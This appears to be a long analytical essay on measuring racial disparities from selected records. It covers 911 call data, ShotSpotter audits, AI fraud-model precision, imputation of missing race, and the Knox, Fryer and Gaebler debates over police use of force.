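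These figures are consistent with the positive Δ(u), because they describe who experiences force in the whole city, whereas Δ(u) compares people whom callers have already reported. In the over-flagging example, the process acted against more minority people (216 per 1,000, compared with 168), but Δ was +0.16. Over-reporting would produce both high overall force against Black residents and a positive gap among reported people.

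Other explanations would produce the same combination. The federal investigation came before the period covered by the study's data, and the city's police were under a reform agreement for most of that period. Newsday quotes the lead federal monitor as seeing no remaining unconstitutional patterns in the department's numbers. The department's own audit, NOPD's *2021 Bias-Free Policing Annual Report*, found no disparities in many of its programs, with a few notable exceptions. If those assessments are right, they weaken the presumption of anti-minority policing used to rule out the other two cases, although they give no reason to think police were biased against white people.

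Callers may have reported too few minority offenders rather than too many innocent people, perhaps because victims and witnesses in some neighborhoods distrusted the police. Or the independence assumption may have failed, with violations less common among minority people in a district than among white people there.

Han and colleagues say they want to inform reforms rather than assign blame, and that any reform should rely on recent data. Reform still depends on which explanation is correct. A city that accepted the over-reporting account might train its call-takers to question vague reports. If the real problem was that victims did not call, that training could make it worse.

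### Filling in the missing race

The test requires the number of people of each race whom callers reported, but officers recorded race only for the people they stopped. The share of calls that did not lead to a stop was 99.9% in New York, 98% in Seattle, and 94% in New Orleans. The New Orleans police also list the inability to link calls to demographic groups as a constraint on their own audit.

Han and colleagues estimated the missing counts of reported people by race. Within each precinct, they matched each type of call, such as reports of a suspicious person, to the corresponding types of stop. They calculated the racial mix of the people stopped after such calls, and assumed that all the people reported in that type of call had the same mix. They multiplied this mix by the number of calls to estimate a count for each race, then added up the call types to get the precinct's totals.

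The researchers point out that this method is less crude than applying the racial mix of all stops to all calls. It allows for the possibility that burglary calls lead to stops more often than noise complaints and involve a different mix of people. But it assumes that within one type of call, officers' decisions to stop someone are unrelated to race, which is one of the things the test is supposed to check.

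The consequence follows from simple algebra. Suppose that each type of stop matches only one type of call. Let N be the number of calls of some type in a precinct, S the number of stops that follow, and S_d the number of those stops that involve race d. The method estimates the number of calls about race d as N × S_d/S. The estimated stop rate for race d is therefore

S_d / (N × S_d/S) = S/N

Whatever officers did, the estimated stop rate within a call type is the same for every race, so the test cannot detect bias in the decision to stop someone.

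The method can hide a disparity in stops, as an invented example shows. Callers in one precinct report 1,000 suspicious people, 500 of them Black and 500 white. Officers stop 60 of the Black people and 20 of the white people, so a reported Black person is three times as likely to be stopped. The analyst does not know the race of the 1,000 people reported, only that 75% of the 80 people stopped were Black. The method applies that share to all 1,000, which gives 750 Black people and 250 white people, and a stop rate of 8% for both groups.

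The estimated gap can also have the wrong sign. Suppose officers stopped many of those 60 Black people on slight suspicion and soon let them go, and so used force in 12 of the 60 stops, compared with 8 of the 20 stops of white people.

| | Black | White | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reported | 500 | 500 | |
| People reported, as estimated | 750 | 250 | |
| People stopped | 60 | 20 | |
| People who experience force | 12 | 8 | |
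| True rate of force among people reported | 2.4% | 1.6% | −0.8 points |
| Estimated rate of force among people reported | 1.6% | 3.2% | +1.6 points |

In this example, Black people who are reported to the police face force more often, but the analyst finds a gap in the other direction, like the one in New Orleans. The bias lies entirely in the officers' decisions about whom to stop, and callers have not over-reported anyone.

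Within a single call type, the estimated rate of force is the rate of force per stop multiplied by S/N, which is the same for every race. The call records therefore change the scale of the comparison but not its direction. The analyst is back to comparing what happens to people after a stop, which Knox and colleagues warned against. Nobody knows whether this happened in New Orleans, but the data cannot rule out this explanation, which puts the blame on the police.

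The effect of over-reporting can disappear in the same way. In the earlier example, if each flag is a call of one type and the action is the stop itself, the true stop rates are 54% for the minority and 70% for the majority. Across both groups there are 640 calls and 384 stops, so the method gives both groups a stop rate of 60%, and the gap of +0.16 that over-reporting produced disappears. If the New Orleans gap does reflect over-reporting, it must have affected the results in another way. For example, officers may have used less force against the innocent people they stopped, or calls about minority people may have been concentrated in types that seldom lead to stops.

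If a type of stop matches several types of call, the estimated stop rates within one call type no longer have to be equal. They still do not recover the true rates, because every estimate of whom callers reported comes from the people police stopped. This is a particular problem for the claim about how New Orleans callers treated people of different races, because race was missing from almost all of the calls.

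### Calls pass through other hands first

Matching by type is also a problem if the type itself depends on race. *Coding Bias* (Pandey, 2024) examined this in Columbus, Ohio, where call-takers assign each call one of nearly 130 police codes. The code affects the police response. The code for a person with a gun requires at least two officers, one trained with a rifle or shotgun, along with a sergeant and a helicopter. The code for a suicide attempt requires two officers, one trained in crisis intervention.

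Pandey studied calls that may have involved a gun. A language model converted the call-takers' written summaries, with mentions of race removed, into numbers, and an algorithm sorted them into 275 clusters of similar incidents. Pandey then compared calls from the same cluster and the same police precinct. In domestic conflicts, call-takers and dispatchers were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use the code for a person with a gun if the person involved was not white, an increase of about a third. The difference was 6.2 points in behavioral health crises and 1.5 points in other kinds of gun call.

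The same call-takers usually wrote the summaries, so the summaries are not neutral descriptions. If the call-takers also described nonwhite people in more alarming terms, comparing calls with similar summaries would understate the bias. A large share of the summaries did not mention race. The results come from a preliminary draft about one city and one kind of call, so they do not show that coding in New York, New Orleans or Seattle had the same flaw.

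If it did, a dispute involving a Black man and an identical one involving a white man could enter the data as different types of call. The first would bring more officers and perhaps a greater chance of a stop. Δ(u) could reflect some of this difference, but an analyst could not tell it apart from a real difference between the incidents. Han and colleagues' model would also attribute the difference to the police, because the model has only two steps, the report and everything after it. A city that responded by retraining its patrol officers would not change how calls are classified, which is where the difference arose.

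Pandey found some sign of such an effect on arrests. In comparable domestic conflicts, officers were 1.5 percentage points more likely to make an arrest when the person was not white, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for dispatch decisions. Pandey describes this as suggestive, not causal, and found no racial difference in officers' actions for other kinds of call.

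Han and colleagues call their method of inferring race "clearly not yet perfect" because, for example, call-takers may respond more readily to calls about people of some races, which would make the people stopped unrepresentative of the people reported. They propose collecting recordings and transcripts of 911 calls next, to identify the race of the person reported. Where callers mention race, this would give the test a real denominator and allow it to detect bias in the decision to stop. Callers who leave race out would still be a problem, particularly if they do so more often for one group than another. Recordings also cannot establish whether the person reported had done anything wrong, so an analyst who found the New Orleans gap again would still need other grounds for choosing between biased callers and biased police as the explanation.

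## What changes when an AI system does the flagging

Han and colleagues argue that when an AI system's flags are almost always right, a gap in action rates mainly reflects how reviewers treat violators. This argument depends on the system's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct (1 − ξ). One of their examples is gunshot detection, and several American cities have audited their detectors.

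### What police find after a gunshot alert

Most of the evidence concerns ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking. Its software picks out sounds that resemble gunshots, and an employee listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 17 months in which officers answered 50,176 alerts. Officers found evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9%.

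New York's figures are similar. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* sampled eight months from 2022 and 2023. In those months, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of each month's alerts as shootings. They counted an alert as confirmed if, for example, they found shell casings, video, a witness or a victim, or if somebody also called 911 about a shooting. In June 2023 they confirmed 122 of 940 alerts (13%) and judged 47 (5%) unfounded, for instance because the noise was firecrackers. They could not determine whether the other 771 (82%) were shootings.

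Those 771 alerts make it impossible to calculate precision. If all of them were real gunfire, ξ was 5%, and if none were, it was 87%. Brad Lander, then the New York City Comptroller, said in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) that false positives sent officers to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time, which counts every unsettled alert as false. SoundThinking asserts in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, which would make ξ zero whatever officers found.

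The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Glance NYPD Shotspotter* (2024) quotes the police department's more modest position. The department said that it can confirm only shootings that leave evidence, and that it was open to a better standard but had not received one. It also argued that later investigation might confirm more alerts, but it does not track whether this happens.

Pittsburgh's City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) gives a much higher figure, rating 63% of alerts "productive". But that includes the 45% of alerts that officers closed as needing no report. Only 16% led to a report, and officers marked 25% as unfounded. If "unfounded" means nobody fired a gun, at least a quarter of the alerts were false. Calls to 911 about gunfire did almost as well: 61% were productive, 14% led to a report and 24% were unfounded. Han and colleagues treat 911 calls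 as a source that mixes real crimes with innocent people, and on this evidence gunshot alerts belong in the same category.

Gettleman and Kendall (2025), in *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, studied 18 months of alerts in a North Carolina city and concluded that they could not assess the system's accuracy. Officers could not confirm most alerts, and the data did not separate false alarms from real gunfire that left no trace.

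In December 2026, Phoenix's council voted to spend up to $6.1 million over five years to keep using FireFLY, a ShotSpotter rival that uses machine learning to classify sounds. In *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, Buchanan (2026) reports that most research on the technology concerns ShotSpotter and that a small 2021 study gave FireFLY only "preliminary support". Phoenix police say the sensors cut response times from 18 minutes to 12, but a faster response doesn't show that an alert was correct.

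Even a perfectly precise gunshot detector would not supply the data the test requires, because it locates a noise rather than a person. Han and colleagues assume that each incident involves one person of interest, who either committed the crime or did not. A correct alert shows that somebody fired a gun, but the person officers stop nearby may be a bystander. Chicago's auditors could match only 1,056 alerts (2.1%) to a recorded stop, and fewer than 2 in 10 of the stops produced a gun. The remaining alerts had no recorded stop from which to learn anyone's race, so an analyst would again have to guess the race of the people flagged from the race of the people stopped.

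### How precise is precise enough

Other AI systems do flag individuals, and some may be quite precise. Suppose that a fraud model is right about 90% of the majority people it flags and 80% of the minority people, so the false-flag shares are 10% and 20%. Reviewers treat everyone alike, acting against 90% of flagged violators and 30% of flagged innocents. The action rates are then

Majority: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%

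Minority: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

Δ is +0.06, and with 1,000 flagged cases in each group, the 95% interval would be about +0.03 to +0.09. Reviewers treated both groups alike, but the model was twice as likely to be wrong when it flagged someone from the minority. An auditor who assumed that the model was accurate enough for Han and colleagues' argument to apply would wrongly conclude that reviewers were harsher on guilty people from the majority.

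The size of this mistake has a limit. Rearranging the earlier formula for Δ(u), with primes again marking the minority, gives

Δ(u) − (a₁ − a₁′) = ξ′(a₁′ − a₀′) − ξ(a₁ − a₀)

The left-hand side is the error an auditor makes by treating Δ(u) as the difference in how reviewers treat violators. If reviewers act against violators at least as often as against innocents, each term on the right lies between zero and that group's false-flag share, so the error cannot exceed the larger of the two shares. An auditor who wants to rule out an error of 5 percentage points needs a false-flag share below 5% in both groups. With New York's upper limit of 87%, the bound is too loose to be useful.

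The auditor also needs the precision for each group, but a vendor may publish only the average. If the fraud model flagged 800 majority people and 200 minority people, 120 of the 1,000 would be innocent, and the vendor could truthfully advertise a precision of 88%.

### When reviewers see the machine's assessment

Reviewers can reproduce a model's disparity even if they ignore group. Suppose a model flags 160 violators and 80 innocents per 1,000 people in each group, so parity in flagging holds. It also labels each flagged case urgent or routine. It labels violators equally well in both groups, but it labels far more of the minority's flagged innocents urgent. Reviewers rely entirely on the label, acting in 90% of urgent cases and 30% of routine ones.

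| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged violators labeled urgent | 120 of 160 | 120 of 160 |
| Flagged innocents labeled urgent | 20 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Action rate in urgent cases | 90% | 90% |
| Action rate in routine cases | 30% | 30% |
| Action rate among flagged innocents | 45% | 75% |
| Action rate among all flagged | 65% | 75% |

Δ is −0.10, so the auditor would correctly conclude that something is unequal. Parity in review has failed by definition, because flagged innocent people from the minority are more likely to face the action. But training reviewers to ignore race would change nothing, because they already ignore it. The organization would have to fix the labels or hide them from reviewers, as DWP does with its model's risk ratings.

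Police answering a gunshot alert see an assessment of the incident. New York's alerts include the number of shots, whether there seem to be several shooters, and whether ShotSpotter's staff suspect automatic weapons. An officer who expects automatic weapons may well treat a bystander differently than an officer who expects firecrackers would.

Alerts can also influence officers in cases the system never flagged. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General searched officers' written accounts of stops and found 1,366 that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert in the data. In a sample of 72 of these, many referred to the general volume of alerts in the area. The auditors concluded that the technology had changed how some officers perceive and interact with people where alerts are frequent. A parity test would treat those stops as the officers' own initiative and exclude them,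 although earlier alerts helped cause them.

Reviewers may also accept whatever the machine flags, which affects the test in the opposite way. In the fraud example, the action rates were 84% and 78%. If reviewers accept half the flags without looking and judge the rest as before, the rates become 92% and 89%, and Δ halves to +0.03. If they accept every flag, both rates are 100% and Δ is zero, even though the share of flagged people who are innocent is still twice as high in the minority. The more reviewers defer to a model, the less an auditor can learn about the model from their decisions. An auditor should therefore check how often reviewers overrule the model before treating a small gap as evidence of fairness, because if they almost never do, Δ(u) will be close to zero however unfair the flags are.

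### When the verdict is the only record of the truth

An auditor who knew ξ for each group could correct for differences in the model's precision. But the reviewer's decision is usually the only evidence in the review log of who was innocent, and treating it as the truth makes the audit circular. In the fraud example, an auditor who assumed that the reviewers cleared all the innocent people and no one else would estimate false-flag shares of 16% and 22%, when the true figures are 10% and 20%.

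Biased reviewers make the estimate worse by hiding evidence that the model flags too many innocent people in the minority. If they act against 60% of the minority's flagged innocents instead of 30%, the minority's action rate rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%, the same as the majority's. Δ is then zero, and the model appears equally precise for both groups.

If the organization trains its next model on these decisions, the error can spread, because every innocent person reviewers acted against becomes an example of a violator. People who resemble them will get higher scores, and if reviewers remain harsh, their decisions will appear to confirm those scores. DWP risks this problem because it counts a flag as correct when an employee refuses payment, although hiding the rating at least keeps it from directly influencing the employee's decision.

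Shell casings and gunshot wounds can confirm a gunshot detection alert, and they exist regardless of what an officer thinks. But whether officers find casings depends on how hard they look, and they may look harder in some neighborhoods than in others.

### Cases that never reach a reviewer

ShotSpotter's software and staff dismiss most of the sounds its sensors pick up before they reach the police. A social media platform may instead have its model remove the most suspicious posts without human review. Police officers and moderators never see these cases, so logs of their reviews cover only the cases in between. If a platform's model gave unusually high scores to innocent posts in one dialect, it would automatically remove the worst-affected posts, and reviewers might see few of its most serious mistakes.

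Violations that the system misses are even harder to count, because someone else has to notice them. In Manhattan in 2022, ShotSpotter sent police 1,518 alerts, failed to detect 156 confirmed shootings, and misclassified another 57 as other noises. Police learned of these 213 shootings in other ways, such as 911 calls. If police confirmed Manhattan alerts at the citywide rates found in the sampled months, the system caught between 36% and 59% of the borough's confirmed shootings.

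The company blamed noise, building density and the nature of construction around Harlem, a historically Black neighborhood. The auditors did not compare racial groups, but a detector that works badly in certain streets will miss more shootings involving the people who live there. Victims in those streets would get less help from it, and the review log would omit their cases. Limited coverage also leaves shootings undetected. Fayetteville's sensors cover about 3% of the city, in areas where 12% of its recorded gunshot incidents took place, so the system can flag almost none of the rest.

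New York's contract set a target for missed shootings. The score was the number of alerts divided by alerts plus known misses, and it had to be at least 90%. But every alert counted as a success, whether or not anyone had fired a gun. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts and 30 known misses, for a score of 78%, and another 165 false alarms would have raised it to 90%.

Over time, a machine may also reduce the number of independent reports that reveal its misses. Pittsburgh's auditors found that 911 calls about gunfire had fallen by half since 2014, the year the city began using ShotSpotter, and research in St. Louis found a drop of about 30% after the sensors were installed. If residents assume that the sensors will alert the police, fewer of them may call about the shots the sensors miss. The number of known misses would then fall even if the system had not become better at detecting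 gunfire.

Researchers can also use automated alerts to judge how willing residents are to call 911. The Chicago auditors cite a finding that only 12.4% of gunfire incidents in Washington led to a 911 call. That finding relies on ShotSpotter data to count the gunfire, so any false alerts would make residents appear less willing to call than they are.

### Adjusting for the model's score

An auditor who has the model's scores might compare only people with the same score to make the comparison fairer, but this can hide the disparity the auditor is looking for. In the example with urgent and routine labels, the minority's innocent people are treated worse because of the labels they receive. Reviewers act in 90% of urgent cases and 30% of routine cases in both groups, so comparing only people with the same label would show no disparity.

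This error is called *included-variable bias*. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) explains it with the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. An analyst who compared only employees with the same education would have found a smaller racial gap, but this would not have shown that the policy was fair, because the diploma requirement was the policy in dispute.

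Leaving variables out can also mislead an analyst. If lenders consider applicants' payment histories, which differ between groups but aren't in the data, the analyst may see discrimination where there is none. Jung and colleagues therefore control for a single quantity, the risk that the decision is meant to address. They first estimate each person's risk from all the available information, including group membership, because the same facts can imply different risks in different groups. Women, for example, reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. They then compare decisions about people from different groups who have the same estimated risk. Finally, they test how strong the effect of an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

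They applied this method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying one. A standard analysis that controlled for everything in the data substantially understated these disparities.

The method needs an independent record of the truth. A search shows whether the person searched had a weapon, but the only outcome in a typical review log is the reviewer's decision. A risk model trained on that outcome would estimate how likely reviewers are to act against someone, and controlling for the estimate would hide the disparity again. An AI system's own score is safe to use as a control only if the auditor has evidence that the same score means the same chance of a violation in each group.

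### Uneven gaps in the training data

A model can favor one group because that group's records are less complete. American government agencies often have medical records for people with public insurance but not for people with private insurance. If a privately insured person has had ten treatments, the agency's file may show zero, as it would for someone who has had none. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies this kind of gap. It is harder to handle than a blank field because nobody knows which zeros are correct.

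Suppose, for example, that half of the 1,000 people in each of two groups have a certain history, and that everyone with the history is a violator and nobody else is. The agency's records are complete for the first group, which relies on public services, but include only half of the histories in the second. Across both groups, 1,250 people have no recorded history, and 250 of them are violators. A model trained on accurate outcomes would therefore estimate a risk of 20% for people without a recorded history and 100% for people with one. A recorded history adds 80 percentage points to the estimated risk, although the true effect of the history is 100 points. Akpinar and colleagues prove that in a simple linear model, such gaps in the records shrink the estimated effect of the incomplete variable, and that bigger gaps shrink it more.

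If the agency flags only people with a recorded history, it will flag all 500 violators in the first group and 250 in the second. People who rely on public services are then twice as likely to be flagged for the same conduct. Yet no innocent person has been flagged, so the model's precision is 100% in both groups. Even-handed reviewers will act against the same share of flagged people in each group, and Δ will be zero. Han and colleagues' argument about accurate AI holds perfectly in this case, but it shows only that the reviewers are even-handed, not that the whole process is.

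In the researchers' experiments with real data, uneven records usually widened disparities, though in theory they can also narrow them, for instance by offsetting a difference in the other direction. Correcting the model's estimate of each variable's effect was not enough, because new cases have the same gaps in their records, and this correction sometimes made the results less fair. The researchers' own corrections had some success.

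### Missing and misrecorded group labels

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows each person's group. When race is missing, analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses, using census figures to give each person a probability of belonging to each group. Someone with an 80% chance of being Black then adds 0.8 to the count of Black people and a total of 0.2 to the counts for other groups.

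Even accurate probabilities of group membership can produce the wrong disparity. Suppose that reviewers act against 60% of flagged minority people and 40% of flagged majority people. Of 200 flagged people, 100 have names and addresses that give them an 80% chance of belonging to the minority, and the other 100 have a 20% chance. If these probabilities are exactly right, reviewers act against 56 people in the first hundred and 44 in the second. Weighting these results by the probabilities gives action rates of 53.6% for the minority and 46.4% for the majority. The measured gap is 7.2 points instead of 20 because the weighting counts some of each group's outcomes toward the other group's rate.

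*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) measured this error in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the usual method estimated 24.1. The paper's alternative method estimated 48.5. It assumes that surnames don't affect the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. That assumption would fail if the surname itself influenced the decisions of reviewers or the output of a model that processes names.

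Census figures describe everyone in an area, but a review log includes only the people the system flagged. If the system flags one group more often, a flagged person with a given surname and address is more likely to belong to that group than the census suggests. The auditor would then need to already know the racial make-up of the flagged people to estimate it properly.

Recorded labels can mislead too, particularly if the decision-maker fills them in. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) compared the race that child-protection investigators in Michigan recorded with the race families had reported in school records. About 9% of white children and 11% of Black children had a different race in the investigators' files, usually "multiracial" or "other". Researchers comparing Black and white families often drop such children. The misclassified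 children appeared to be at lower risk of future maltreatment, so dropping them changes the average risk of the groups being compared.

Investigators in Michigan take cases in rotation, so the researchers could compare decisions about similar children. They estimated how much more often investigators placed Black children in foster care than white children with the same potential for maltreatment at home. Relying on the investigators' labels hid about 24% of that disparity.

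Organizations need reliable labels to correct a disparity as well as to find one. Baron and colleagues calculated what would happen if an AI system recommended placement above a certain level of predicted risk, with a different threshold for each race. Lowering the threshold for white children by about 4% would remove the disparity among families under investigation. But the state's hotline staff had already created a disparity by choosing which calls to investigate, and removing that too would require lowering the threshold by about another 2%. A recommendation system tuned only on the cases that reached an investigator would leave the earlier disparity in place.

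## Estimating the size of a disparity from selected records

An auditor can sometimes show that a process is unequal without knowing how unequal it is. Statisticians have debated this problem most closely for police use of force in New York, where officers file a record when they stop someone but not when they let someone pass. Here, the stop is the flag (R) and the use of force is the action (Y).

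### Force per stop

Roland Fryer's *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (2019) used these records of about 5 million pedestrian stops from 2003 to 2013, along with other data. It compared how often officers used force against stopped people of different races, adjusting for details such as the precinct and the person's behavior. The study found racial bias in lesser kinds of force but none in lethal force.

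Knox and colleagues objected that force per stop understates bias if officers stop minority civilians on weaker grounds, even if control variables make the civilians they encounter comparable across racial groups.

The researchers define the effect of race by imagining a different person in the same encounter. For each recorded stop of a minority civilian, they ask whether the officer would have used force if a white civilian had been there instead, behaving the same way. In some of these encounters the officer would have let a white civilian pass, and so would have used no force. Let ρ (rho) be the share of minority stops of this kind, m the rate of force in recorded stops of minority civilians, and w the rate in recorded stops of white civilians. The average effect of race on force in the minority stops is then

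m − (1 − ρ)w = (m − w) + ρw

(The gap here is minority minus white, the reverse of Δ(u).) The method rests on four assumptions:

- Officers never use force without recording a stop.
- They never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass.
- Force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only a minority civilian.
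- Within the recorded context, officers' encounters with minority civilians resemble their encounters with white civilians.

Suppose that officers use force in 20% of stops in both groups and that ρ is 0.32. The visible gap is zero, but the formula gives a disparity of 20% − 0.68 × 20%, or 6.4 percentage points. Almost a third of the force against minority civilians would not have happened if they had been white, because officers would not have stopped them.

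Extending the estimate to all recorded stops produces a range. The analyst now also has to ask how much force officers would have used if the white people they stopped had been minority civilians. Officers would have stopped anyone in those encounters. The minority records mix such encounters with stops that only a minority civilian would experience, and nobody can separate the two. If force is equally common in both, the effect is at its minimum:

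(m − w) + ρw(1 − s)

Here s is the white share of all stops. The effect is largest if as much of the force as possible took place in encounters where officers would stop anyone. That adds

sρ(m − b) / (1 − ρ)

where b is the lowest rate of force that the other minority stops could have had: zero or (m + ρ − 1)/ρ, whichever is larger. In the example, if 10% of stops involve white civilians, the bounds are 5.8 and 6.7 points.

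The range is this narrow only because the example fixes ρ. The stop records are consistent with any value of ρ from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

A test can therefore be valid even when an estimate is not. To test the hypothesis that race affects neither stops nor force, an analyst can set ρ to zero, because the hypothesis rules out discriminatory stops. The formula then reduces to m − w, and a gap larger than chance would explain is evidence against the hypothesis, just as a nonzero Δ(u) is in the observational parity test. To estimate the size of the effect, the analyst can't assume the hypothesis is true, so the value of ρ must come from another source.

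### Ten percent or 39 percent

Knox and colleagues took their value from research on New York by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, who had compared police stops with previous arrests in each racial group. Knox and colleagues calculated that differences in arrest rates left 32% of stops of Black people unexplained. A separate study of how often stops turned up evidence implies a share of at least 34%. The agreement is reassuring, but neither study had data on the people officers saw but did not stop.

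Officers used force against Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times in these records. If officers never discriminated in stops, about 10% of those uses of force would count as discriminatory. With ρ at about a third, the figure is 39%, or roughly 307,000 incidents instead of 75,000. The correction matters for serious force too:

| Extra uses of force per 1,000 stops if the civilian is Black rather than white | Assuming no bias in stops | Corrected bounds |
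|---|---|---|
| Hands or anything more severe | 23.5 | 87.0 to 96.7 |
| Handcuffs or more | 4.0 | 16.6 to 19.1 |
| Pointing a weapon or more | 0.55 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| Baton or pepper spray | 0.07 | 0.17 to 0.19 |

In the top row, the correction contributes about 63 of the 87 incidents at the lower bound. Almost three quarters of that estimate therefore comes from the assumed share of discriminatory stops, and the rest comes from the gap observed in the records.

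Knox and colleagues also found an unrelated problem in Fryer's analysis of more serious force. The analysis dropped every stop in which officers used only less serious force. For batons and pepper spray, this discarded 99.8% of all uses of force. Knox and colleagues restored those stops and counted them as having no serious force.

### When the auditor sees what the reviewer saw

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, defend using comparisons within selected records to answer a narrower question. In their example, a prosecutor reads a police report about an arrested person and decides whether to press charges. They ask how the decision would change if the report gave a different race but was otherwise the same. They don't ask whether police would have arrested a person of another race.

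Let Z be the race that the prosecutor perceives, X the recorded facts of the case, and Y(z) the decision that the prosecutor would make on perceiving race z. The condition they call *subset ignorability* is

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, R = 1, for each race z

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and R = 1 marks an arrest. Take all the arrested people with the same recorded facts, and imagine that the prosecutor perceived every one of them as white. The condition requires that the prosecutor would then charge the people who are in fact recorded as Black at the same rate as those recorded as white. The same must hold if the prosecutor perceived them all as Black. The method also requires *overlap*, meaning that every combination of facts occurs among arrested people of both races. If both conditions hold, the analyst can compare charging rates within each set of identical facts and average the gaps, weighting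 each by its share of arrests.

In the earlier example where Δ was +0.10, only the flagging was unequal. The gap arose because reviewers could partly distinguish violators from innocents using evidence the auditor lacked. An auditor who had that evidence and compared only cases where it was the same would correctly find no bias in review.

Gaebler and colleagues checked the argument by simulating police who discriminate in whom they arrest and prosecutors who discriminate in whom they charge. When the analyst had the race, criminal record and police report that the prosecutor used, the method recovered the prosecutor's bias accurately, however biased the arrests were. When the analyst lacked the report, the method underestimated the bias, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 1% to 30% of simulations, depending on the settings.

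The researchers then examined 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people arrested and 50% of the white people. After adjustment for the recorded facts, the rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the data lacked some of what prosecutors saw, such as forensic evidence. A missing factor as influential as all the recorded ones except the alleged offense could have hidden an effect of more than 13 points. The researchers considered a factor that strong to be an extreme scenario and concluded that perceived race had a limited effect on charging.

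### Do two biases have to cancel?

In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) replied that subset ignorability could hold only by coincidence in studies of police use of force. Suppose that officers stop anyone they see committing an assault, but stop only minority civilians for jaywalking. All stops of white civilians are then for assault, while stops of minority civilians are for either assault or jaywalking. Subset ignorability would require officers to be exactly as ready to use force against a jaywalker as against someone committing an assault.

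If officers also make some stops that only white civilians would experience, the condition holds only when two different mixtures of stops have the same average rate of force. In one of the researchers' examples, a third of minority stops are for assault and two thirds are for jaywalking, while two thirds of white stops are for assault and a third are white-only stops. Suppose officers would use force against a minority civilian in all of the assault stops, 75% of the jaywalking stops and 50% of the white-only stops. Both mixtures average 83%. If the jaywalking rate were 70% instead, the average would be 80% for the minority mixture and 83% for the white mixture, so the condition would fail.

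Officers' encounters with the two groups may also differ from the start in unrecorded ways. The researchers prove that the condition can then hold only if the bias from those differences exactly offsets the bias from selective stops.

This is a convincing argument against relying on subset ignorability for force that follows a stop. The same officer makes both decisions, and an unrecorded suspicion can lead to the stop and then to the force. In a later version of their paper, Gaebler and colleagues themselves call officers' use of force a challenging case, because it is hard to imagine changing the civilian's perceived race between the two decisions.

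The objection is much weaker against the prosecutor example. A prosecutor who has only the file to go on would, on average, make the same decision about two people with identical files if the prosecutor perceived them as the same race. This is true however the police chose whom to arrest, and it doesn't require any biases to cancel. Knox and colleagues accept that selection bias disappears if no unrecorded factor influences the later decision, but they don't believe this describes police stops.

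In an AI audit, the auditor can reasonably compare decisions on similar files if the organization gives reviewers a fixed file and keeps a copy. If reviewers also phone the claimant or search the web, the auditor lacks some of the information they used, like an analyst without the police report.

Even complete records of the cases that reach a review support conclusions only about the review, which can be fair and still pass on a disparity that began with arrests. In the county that Gaebler and colleagues studied, prosecutors charged Black and white people arrested for drug possession at nearly identical rates, yet 464 of the 748 people they charged (62%) were Black, far above the Black share of residents.

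### The people whom officers let pass

The analysis in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2020) includes people whom officers see but don't stop, partly because an effect estimated only among recorded stops can have the wrong sign. The paper gives hypothetical cases in which officers discriminate against minority civilians in both stops and force, yet the average effect of race on force among recorded stops is negative.

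They propose the *causal risk ratio*, which is the chance of force in an encounter if the civilian belongs to the minority, divided by the chance if the civilian is white. It equals

(m / w) × (odds that a stopped person is from the minority) / (odds that an encountered person is from the minority)

The correction to m/w, called the bias factor, is the ratio of the two groups' stop rates. If minority civilians make up 80% of stops but 25% of encounters, their odds are 4 among stops and 1/3 among encounters, so the bias factor is 12. The formula still requires that all stops be reported and that encounters be comparable. It drops Knox and colleagues' assumptions that officers never make white-only stops and that force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only minority civilians.

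In the New York records, officers used force against stopped Black people 1.29 times as often as against stopped white people. After the correction, the ratio ranges from 13.6 to 32.3, depending on which survey is used to represent the people officers encounter.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Knox and colleagues' correction. If officers never make white-only stops, a bias factor B corresponds to a ρ of 1 − 1/B. Even the lowest ratio, 13.6, implies a bias factor of about 10.5 and so a ρ of about 0.9, while Knox and colleagues used a ρ of about a third for the same city. Their figure allows for differences between precincts and in past arrests, whereas Zhao and colleagues' main estimates treat police encounters as a cross-section of a survey population. If officers patrol more heavily where Black people live, Black people will make up a larger share of encounters than of the survey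 population, and the ratio will be too high.

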